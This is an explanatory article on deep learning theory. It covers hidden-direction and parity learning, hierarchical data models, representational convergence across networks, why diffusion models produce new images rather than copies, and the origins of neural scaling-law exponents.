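Kernels and linear predictors learn strong components first, so if the answer depends mainly on the 100 strongest, a few hundred examples may be enough, however many pixels the images have. But the strong components need not be the useful ones. Overall brightness accounts for much of the variation between photographs but is little help in telling whether they show a dog. Random images with the same power spectrum as photographs look like clouds, so the spectrum also doesn't capture edges and objects.

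### A few hidden directions

The output y may depend on only a few linear combinations of the inputs. In a single-index model, y = g(w · x), where x is a list of d independent standard normal inputs, w is an unknown direction of length 1, and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index model uses several directions, y = g(w₁ · x, …, w_k · x), with k much smaller than d.

Suppose each example has 1,000 input variables and the target is y = (w · x)³ for some fixed vector w. A fixed kernel, such as the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, treats all directions alike. It has to fit all of the about 167 million cubic combinations of the variables, so it needs a comparable number of examples. A network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards w, and then it only has to fit a curve in one variable.

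How many examples it takes to find w depends on g. Theorists write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z,

and are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard normal variable. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree, above zero, that appears in this sum. To see why it matters, let v be a hidden unit's weights, also of length 1, and let m = v · w be their overlap with the true direction. Then

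E[He_k(v · x) He_k(w · x)] = k! mᵏ,

so the pull of the gradient towards w is proportional to m^(k−1). A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. With an exponent of 1, the pull has its full strength from the start. With an exponent of 3, it begins about 1,000 times weaker. Averaging over n examples leaves noise of about 1/√n, so the pull becomes visible after roughly d^(k−1) examples, and finding all d entries of w takes at least about d.

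Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved results of this form, with extra logarithmic factors, for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Since z³ = He₃(z) + 3z, the cubic target has an exponent of 1, and the network needs thousands of examples, while the kernel needs 167 million. For He₃ alone, the exponent is 3 and the network needs about a million examples. Researchers later showed that reusing examples can reduce the number needed to roughly d, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial g.

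Simon and colleagues describe an empirical regularity in which a network's first-layer weights become largest during training along the few input directions that most affect its output. This identifies the directions the network uses, but the correct labels could also depend on others. A network with one hidden layer can already exploit hidden directions, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, so this kind of structure doesn't explain why depth helps.

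### Parity, a structure that gradients miss

A dataset can have a simple rule that gradient descent can't find. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of ten of them, which is called a parity function. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the ten inputs, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 50 examples are nearly always enough to identify the right one.

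The gradient contains almost no information about which ten inputs are the right ones. Knowing nine of them does not help predict the product of all ten, because the tenth is equally likely to keep or flip its sign. More generally, any two different parities are uncorrelated. Let h(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its parameters. Under squared error, the correct answers y affect the average gradient only through E[y h(x)]. Because the parities are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the squares of this quantity over all possible parities add up to at most E[h(x)²]. For a typical choice of ten inputs, the square is therefore at most about E[h(x)²] / (1.7 × 10¹³). Sampling noise hides a signal this small until there are around 10¹³ examples.

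When the answer is the product of two of the 100 inputs, there are only 4,950 possible pairs, and the signal is large enough to find. A product of ten inputs is hard because of gradient descent, not because the examples contain too little information. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can find the ten inputs from little more than 100 noise-free examples if we write the problem in arithmetic modulo 2. Networks trained by gradient descent therefore need data in which they can find parts of the answer before they find the whole rule.

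### Data built from layers of rules

Images and language seem to be hierarchical, with parts made of smaller parts. A photograph of a dog contains a head, the head contains ears and eyes, and those contain edges. Even a patch of fur makes the label "dog" more likely. Cagnetta and colleagues built a mathematical model of this structure, called the random hierarchy model.

Each class label can produce any of m different groups of s high-level features. Each of these features can produce any of m different groups of s lower-level features. This continues for L levels, so the final input has d = s^L features. Every level has a vocabulary of v features, and the rules are chosen at random, except that no two features can produce the same group. Groups that come from the same feature are called "synonyms". The learner sees only the lowest level and the class.

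A small case has two classes, A and B, with s = 2, m = 3, v = 3 and L = 2. The hidden features are X, Y and Z, and the visible ones are a, b and c. Class A produces XX, XY or YZ, and class B produces XZ, YX or ZZ. Each hidden feature then produces one of three pairs of letters. For example, class A might produce XY and then bcaa. There are 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible strings, all equally likely, and counting them gives:

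| Hidden feature | Its pairs of letters | Share in class A when the pair comes first | Share in class A when it comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | ab, bc, ca | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Y | aa, bb, cb | 1/2 | 1 |
| Z | ac, ba, cc | 0 | 1/3 |

The three pairs in each row have the same shares, and the shares differ between rows. A learner that counts how often each pair occurs with each class can therefore work out which pairs are synonyms without seeing X, Y or Z. If it then replaces each pair with its hidden feature, it has six combinations to learn instead of 54 strings. If the data has more levels, the learner can repeat the process.

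Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the first gradient descent step changes each hidden unit's response to a pair according to how often the pair occurs with each class. Given enough data, each unit then responds the same way to synonyms.

The amount of data needed follows from comparing this signal with the sampling noise. A pair's share in a class typically differs from the average by a relative amount of √(mv/m^L), which shrinks with every extra level because more random choices separate the pair from the label. With P training examples, about P/(n_c mv) of them have a given pair in a given position and belong to a given class, where n_c is the number of classes. The relative noise is therefore √(n_c mv/P). The two are equal when

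P = n_c m^L.

Since d = s^L, this is n_c times d raised to the power ln m / ln s, a power of the input size. In experiments, deep convolutional networks learned the task at about this number of examples. Networks with one hidden layer instead needed a number proportional to all the possible inputs, which grows exponentially with d. The table shows what these two rules imply when s = 2 and m, v and n_c are all 8:

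| Input size d | Levels L | Examples for a deep network | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 16 | 4 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The evidence for shallow networks comes from inputs of size 4 with different vocabularies, so the claim that the number of examples they need grows exponentially with d is an extrapolation. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. With enough training examples, the deep networks' internal responses no longer changed when the researchers swapped synonyms, and the test error fell at the same number of examples. When the researchers chose rules that made every group equally common in every class, a generalisation of parity, deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime, which don't learn features, failed on the ordinary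 version of the task.

The model relies on locality, because each rule involves only s neighbouring features, but stacking the rules lets the class depend on combinations of distant inputs. It doesn't rely on low dimension, smoothness or a few hidden directions. With the settings in the table, every possible sequence of features occurs, changing one feature can change the class, and the class depends on all d inputs.

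### Do different networks find the same structure?

If networks succeed by finding structure in the data, then networks with different designs might represent the data in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that even models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues measure how alike two models are by finding an item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model and calculating the share in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more alike. To compare language models with vision models, they used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten,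 compared with the 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that how strongly a language model's ability tracks its similarity to vision models depends on how one measures similarity. Global measures, which compare the whole pattern of similarities between items at once, give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images to see how high the scores went by chance. For one widely used global measure, the correlation between ability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models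 increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data held up. The trend towards more agreement in better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

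These results suggest that images and text share broad categories, and that networks trained on either one learn them. They are weaker evidence that the networks share a single representation, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what that representation would be. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, some of the similarity may also arise because developers favour similar designs and often aim for human-like behaviour.

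### How close are the models to real data?

The main weakness of this work is that it studies data theorists invented. Single-index models have Gaussian inputs, which contain no objects or sentences. In the random hierarchy model, every group of features has exactly one meaning and a fixed place, whereas the word "bank" has several meanings and a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. No accepted test measures how close photographs or text come to any of these models, so we can't say how far the theorems apply to real data.

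Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning CIFAR-10 takes roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training images, using a formula with ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. They describe this as comparable to what modern networks need, but they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because those values seemed reasonable. A fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15, and there is no agreed way to count the levels in a photograph.

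Researchers can also measure real data directly instead of inventing a model of it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measured properties of text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data. This is a small part of the mathematics of partly structured data that Tao said is missing. Simon and colleagues list the rest as an open problem, including which statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns and whether these are the same for different networks.

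## Why do image generators make new images instead of copying their training data?

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. Theorists know exactly which function minimises its training loss, and a model that used this function could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models make new images because training does not reach that minimum.

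### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise of size σ to every pixel of an image x, then train a network to recover x from the noisy image y with as little squared error as possible. They vary the noise from barely visible to overwhelming. The best output, D(y), is the conditional mean, the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by the probability of each one given y. When the noise is high, this average is blurry.

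To generate a picture, the model therefore moves only part of the way towards D(y) before using the network again. When the noise level drops from σ to σ′, a simple version of the rule is

new y = D(y) + (σ′/σ)(y − D(y)).

If the noise level halves, the new y is midway between the old y and D(y). Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.

The rule works because (D(y) − y)/σ² is the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. Each step moves y towards more probable images. If the score is exact for a population of images and the steps are small enough, the generated images have the same distribution as the population.

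### The perfect denoiser only copies

The training loss averages over n training images x₁, …, xₙ instead of a whole population. By Bayes' rule, the denoiser with the lowest training loss is

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²).

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is the probability that y came from training image i.

Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the training set is −1 and 1. After cancelling common factors, the weights are proportional to e^(−y/σ²) and e^(y/σ²), so

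D(y) = (e^(y/σ²) − e^(−y/σ²)) / (e^(y/σ²) + e^(−y/σ²)) = tanh(y/σ²).

At a noise level of 2, an input of 1 gives 0.24, not far from the average of the two training points. At a noise level of 0.25, even an input of 0.1 gives 0.92. Starting from y = 1 and halving the noise each time gives:

| Noise level σ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value y | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
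| Denoiser output D(y) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every positive starting value ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. The model would never generate a number in between, even if the two training points came from a population containing all of those numbers.

The same thing happens with images, and it starts at much higher noise because small differences add up over many pixels. Suppose two images of 3,072 numbers each differ by about 0.2 per number, and we add noise of size 1 to each number in the first. The perfect denoiser typically gives the first image more than 10²⁶ times the weight of the second, even though the noise in each number is five times as large as the difference.

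*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) argues that a diffusion model that reaches its lowest training loss cannot make anything new. The paper contrasts this with benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new data.

### Networks trained on different faces can agree

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of celebrity faces, after removing near-duplicates. The sets ranged from one face to 100,000. Both networks in each pair then generated images from the same starting noise.

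When trained on up to 100 faces, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the results resembled training faces but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble their closest training images. But from some starting noise, the networks' paths separated about halfway through generation and ended at different faces.

This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a low test error, because it shows that the learned function hardly depends on which faces were in the training set. The function could still be wrong, since two networks of the same design can make the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found such errors on pictures of discs that varied in only five ways, where they knew what the best denoiser would do. The network left in some noise that the best denoiser would have removed. Networks also did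 much worse when the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random order, which does not change how well the best possible denoiser can perform.

The networks had 7.6 million parameters, while 100,000 of these faces contain 640 million pixels. The networks may have been too small to memorise so many faces, but that doesn't explain why they generated good new ones.

### A formula for individual images

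In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out the best possible denoiser under two restrictions that convolutional networks impose. These are translation symmetry and locality, which here means that each output pixel depends only on a small patch around it.

Under these restrictions, the best output at a pixel is again a weighted average, but over patches instead of whole images:

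output = Σ wₚ × (central pixel of training patch p), with wₚ proportional to exp(−|patch around the pixel − p|² / 2σ²).

The sum covers every patch at every position in every training image. Different parts of a picture can now move towards different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, each pixel in the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

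For example, suppose the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 × 3. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two images. The local formula can generate any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it, such as stripes two pixels wide. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image. A denoiser with translation symmetry but not locality could generate only shifted copies of the training images.

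Kamb and Ganguli compared the pictures produced by the formula with those that trained networks produced from the same noise. They used small images of digits, clothes, faces and the CIFAR-10 classes. The median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so what forms in one part of the picture does not limit how many legs form elsewhere.

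The formula isn't a pure prediction, because it uses patch sizes that Kamb and Ganguli measured in the trained networks. The patch size shrinks during generation. They also had to adjust the formula for the edges of images, which a network can use to locate a pixel. For one network trained on faces, the formula worked better without translation symmetry, meaning that each patch could match only training patches from the same position.

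The formula is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, its predictions matched the images from one such network with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser's predictions. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula produced an incoherent mosaic.

### Where does locality come from?

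*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from the data instead of the network's convolutions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions built in, relies mostly on nearby pixels. The paper uses these correlations to build a formula that matches a deep network's outputs better than earlier formulas did.

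The data can't be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained slightly different versions of a U-Net, a common network for image generation, on the same 1,000 faces. A U-Net shrinks the image several times and then enlarges it. With three shrinking steps, the network generated fairly realistic new faces. With four, it mostly copied training faces, and with two, it generated badly distorted ones. Using fewer channels per layer, which didn't change the patch size, made the faces blurry. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its design suits the data.

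Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extended the local formula to U-Nets with attention and to diffusion transformers. Early in training, the extended formula predicted these models' individual images well, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined.

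They also calculated when the formula itself starts to copy. In the limit of many images and large patches, this happens when the noisy patch carries more information about its source image than ln n, the amount needed to pick one image out of n. For 50,000 images, ln n is 10.8. At high noise, each pixel carries information proportional to 1/σ², so a patch L pixels wide carries about L²/σ². Setting this equal to ln n gives, up to a constant,

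L = σ√(ln n).

Patches larger than this limit lead to copying, while much smaller ones leave out information that would help remove the noise. The best patch size is therefore close to the limit and shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli had measured.

The result also suggests why large images don't need impossibly large training sets. If the power in an image fell exactly as 1/f² with spatial frequency f, the local formula could use patches of a suitable size without copying, and the number of training images needed, n, wouldn't grow with image size. In real photographs the power falls slightly more slowly, and ln n must grow roughly as the image width raised to an exponent between 0.1 and 0.3. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the width would increase n from 50,000 to about 250,000. If ln n had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, n would increase to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The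 theory leaves out anything else about a network's design or training that might prevent copying.

### Copying takes longer to learn

Even networks large enough to memorise their training data generate new images before they start copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest.

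The generated faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training faces, n. Copying began after about 300n steps, so the two times are equal at roughly 330 faces. With 10,000 faces, copying would start only after about 3 million steps, which leaves a long period in which engineers can stop training and get good new images. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, by the same factor.

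A larger dataset delays copying even when the network sees each face just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using all the training images at every step, which still gave a delay proportional to n, the number of training images.

A better explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before ones that change abruptly. At low noise, the perfect denoiser changes abruptly between training images. In the two-point example, its slope at zero is 1/σ², which is 100 when the noise level σ is 0.1. Bonnaire and colleagues solved the training equations for a network with a fixed random first layer and Gaussian data. When the network is much larger than the dataset, the eigenvalues that control training form two groups. The large eigenvalues control generalisation and don't depend on the number of training examples, n, while the small ones make memorisation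 take a time proportional to n.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same scaling in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They explain it with kernel regression, in which the time needed to learn the sharp features around a single training image is proportional to n. Roughly, this is because each image contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so the gradient towards its own features is weak.

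Their image networks had about 500 million parameters, far more than the 50 million pixel values in their largest training set of 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on that set made no copies if they stopped training when the test loss began to rise. By the end of training, about 1% of its images were copies, compared with 100% for the smaller sets. Two networks trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces each generated nearly identical faces at first, then diverged as each began to copy its own training set. The agreement that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found therefore doesn't require limited capacity.

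### Is the question settled?

Marion and Wu think early stopping and the proportional delay largely explain why diffusion models trained on large datasets don't memorise them. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, confirmed the delay. Larger networks started copying sooner but made better images before the copying began.

They argue that theorists should now ask what a network learns before it starts copying. Its images need to be both new and realistic, since even a model that outputs pure noise avoids copying. The usual quality scores can't measure both, because they compare the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a set of copies can score well. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the scores also got worse for a while during training and then improved, although the training loss was low. They tested one possible explanation, that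 the network learns to remove different amounts of noise at different times, but found no clear pattern.

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) says it is unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) notes that most of the theory concerns models without detailed conditions, and that its results may not carry over to models that have them. A text prompt is one such condition, and very few training images may match it.

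Large generators do copy some of their training images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. They found about 100 near-copies among the 175 million results. The role of repetition fits the theory of training times, because an image that occurs 100 times contributes 100 times as much to the average loss as one that occurs once, so a network should memorise it correspondingly sooner.

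A count of near-copies can miss other kinds of copying. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) notes that most detection methods look for generated images that closely match a single training image. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100 photographs of bedrooms, it generated rooms pieced together from several of the photographs. Such a method could count those rooms as new.

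## Why does error fall so regularly as models and datasets grow?

The loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as engineers add parameters or training data, so they can use small training runs to predict the loss of much larger ones. For a model with N parameters that goes once through D tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), the usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

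E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. The other two terms are the excess loss, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. On logarithmic axes, each excess-loss term is a straight line with the exponent as its slope.

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported such power laws in 2017 for translation, speech, images and text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied transformers and found exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, using a formula with no irreducible loss. They recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models. GPT-3, released the same year, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues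 at DeepMind included the irreducible loss, E, and found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. They concluded that data should grow as fast as parameters. Their model Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, outperformed a model four times its size.

Researchers still use Hoffmann's formula, but they disagree about its exponents. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's results in 2024 and got a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that the formula itself fails when models go through the same text many times. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. Because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data, extra data should lower the loss equally at every model size, but in the experiments it helped large models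 more. A formula that combines the two terms and raises the result to a further power predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann's. This second formula has a data exponent of 0.125 for very large models.

### What an exponent means

If the data exponent is b, using r times as much data multiplies the data term of the excess loss by r^(−b), so halving that term takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

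| Data exponent | Cut in excess loss from ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| 0.125 | 25% | 256 times |
| 0.185 | 35% | 42 times |
| 0.28 | 48% | 12 times |
| 0.37 | 57% | 6.5 times |

Small differences between exponents thus make a large difference to the resources needed, and the estimated exponent depends heavily on the value assumed for E. Suppose the true law is L = 2 + 2D^(−1/3), where E is 2 and D is measured in multiples of the smallest dataset. Ten times the data lowers the loss from 4 to 2.93. If we assumed that E was zero, we would calculate an exponent of 0.14 from these two losses, less than half the true exponent. Nobody can measure E directly, because that would take unlimited data and an unlimited model. Besiroglu's fit gives an E of about 1.8 and Xu's gives about 0.3, although the two used different text.

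### Learning the most important things first

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently used ones first. Let the kth most common skill matter in a share of predictions proportional to k^(−1−α). A model that has learned the first n skills still gets the rest wrong, and their combined share is

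Σ k^(−1−α) over k > n, which is about n^(−α)/α.

If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the excess loss falls as N^(−α). When data is the limit, the model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. The number of examples of the nth skill in a dataset of size D is proportional to D × n^(−1−α), so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

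The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. Under the theory, Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. Besiroglu's refit gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which doesn't fit the theory. A more basic problem is that researchers haven't agreed on a list of skills whose frequencies they could count in advance.

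Kernel theories use the same sum, with the strength of each component of the data in place of the frequency of a skill.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a different explanation in 2020, based on intrinsic dimension. If the data vary in d directions, a network with N parameters can divide them into about N regions and fit a linear function in each. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). A linear fit misses the curvature of the target, so its error is proportional to the width squared, and its squared error is proportional to the width to the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), so 12 dimensions would give an exponent of 1/3.

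Yasaman Bahri and colleagues called this the resolution-limited regime and applied similar reasoning to the number of examples. They distinguished it from a variance-limited regime, in which a small network already has plenty of data and its remaining sampling error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

The dimension argument gives a definite exponent only if we know d. Published estimates for MNIST range from about 7 for the whole dataset to 152 for one of its digits, which would put the exponent between 0.57 and 0.03. Ari Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines the dimension argument with the theory of skills. It uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters, to argue that a dataset forms either one large low-dimensional surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

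### Too many features for the width

Maissam Barkeshli, Alberto Alfarano and Andrey Gromov reported in 2026 that the loss still follows a power law when models train on sequences with no power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. At least some of the power laws in loss must therefore come from the network or from how it trains.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore suggested in 2025 that superposition is one source of this regularity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions, which networks appear to do. If each feature is a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the network's width, at most m features can be perpendicular to one another. With more than m features, some must overlap, so reading off one of these also picks up parts of others.

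Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so the squared error from this interference should fall as 1/m, and doubling the width would halve it. This exponent comes from geometry and doesn't depend on exactly how common each feature is, although Sun, Yang and colleagues note in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) that the frequencies must be sufficiently balanced.

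Word frequencies do change the effect of width in a simpler model that theorists can solve. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a model that predicts each word from the one before it, using fixed random vectors of limited width. They assume that the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−z). If z is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, a width that is a tiny fraction of the vocabulary size removes almost none of the avoidable error. The measured value of z is about 0.94 in each of two standard collections of text.

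### Deriving the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of natural language. In their account, more data lets a model use words further back in the text.

If a model could see only the last n tokens, its lowest possible loss would be the conditional entropy Hₙ. Seeing more tokens can't raise this entropy, and in text it falls roughly as a power law:

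Hₙ − E ∝ n^(−γ).

To use a token n places back, the model needs evidence that it is connected to the next one. For every pair of tokens u and v, compare how often v appears n places after u with how often it would if the two were independent:

Cₙ(u, v) = P(u, and v n places later) − P(u)P(v).

These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. In text, this value also falls roughly as a power law, n^(−β).

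A model trained on D tokens has only estimates of these probabilities. Each estimate is an average of about D zeros and ones, so its error is of order 1/√D. The correlation stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than a constant times D^(−1/2), which means that n must be below a horizon

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If the model makes good use of every token within the horizon and none beyond it, its loss is the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting n* into the power law for the entropy gives

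L(D) − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

Models also make imperfect use of the tokens within the horizon. Adding the nth token to the context lowers the entropy by about n^(−γ−1), and the model starts to learn this improvement once D exceeds about n^(2β). Suppose the share it has not yet learned then falls as (n^(2β)/D)^δ. The total left to learn is

D^(−δ) Σ n^(2βδ−γ−1), summed from n = 1 to n*.

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the most distant tokens contribute most of this sum, and the total again falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). If δ is smaller, the loss falls more slowly, as D^(−δ). The exponent γ/(2β) therefore holds only if learning within the horizon is fast enough. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernels to fail this condition because they learn long contexts too slowly.

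### Comparing the formula with trained models

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The transformers had about 100 million parameters or more, and they tuned the training separately for each amount of data. The ranges for the trained models are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
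|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Trained models, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Trained models, 12 or 8 datasets | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long, which lowers the excess loss by 35%. The measured exponent is somewhat lower than predicted when the fit includes the larger datasets. This is consistent with the theory, because the horizon eventually reaches the model's maximum context length.

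A stricter test uses the loss at each context length n separately. If the theory is right, the curves should all coincide when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). They coincide for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, they coincide best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, which is outside the measured range, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain why. With β = 0.65 the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but that model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185.

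The formula has no adjustable constants, but estimating γ requires a trained model as well as the text. There are too many possible contexts to count, so the team estimated the entropies from the losses of a model trained on the largest dataset. Different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ describes the text. For WikiText, the estimate uses only three context lengths.

The horizons in these experiments reach a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The entropy half of the theory may extend that far. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measured how much large language models' predictions improve each time the context doubles. In books and scientific papers, the improvement shrank as a power law over three orders of magnitude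 of context length, with exponents from 0.27 to 0.38. The improvement did not follow a single power law in computer code or in proofs written for the proof checker Lean. For code, each doubling improved predictions by about the same amount until the context reached roughly a thousand characters.

The assumption of fast learning also has some support. For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted power law. Nobody has checked this for contexts of thousands of tokens.

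### Are the exponents the same for all data?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that changing the data or the details of the network changes the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents. For a network with width m and ℓ layers, they propose

L = E + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ.

The width term comes from superposition. The depth term is the error that remains when many similar layers average out one another's mistakes.

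The exponent of 1/3 comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives it for cases where one answer should get nearly all the probability. To produce such a peaked distribution, the network has to make the overall scale s of its scores large. For an input whose two highest scores differ by sg, the loss is about e^(−sg), so only inputs with g below about 1/s still matter. If very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Gradient descent then increases s at the rate

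ds/dt ∝ −dL/ds ∝ 1/s²,

so s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3), where t is training time. When a model reads its data only once, the amount of data is roughly proportional to t.

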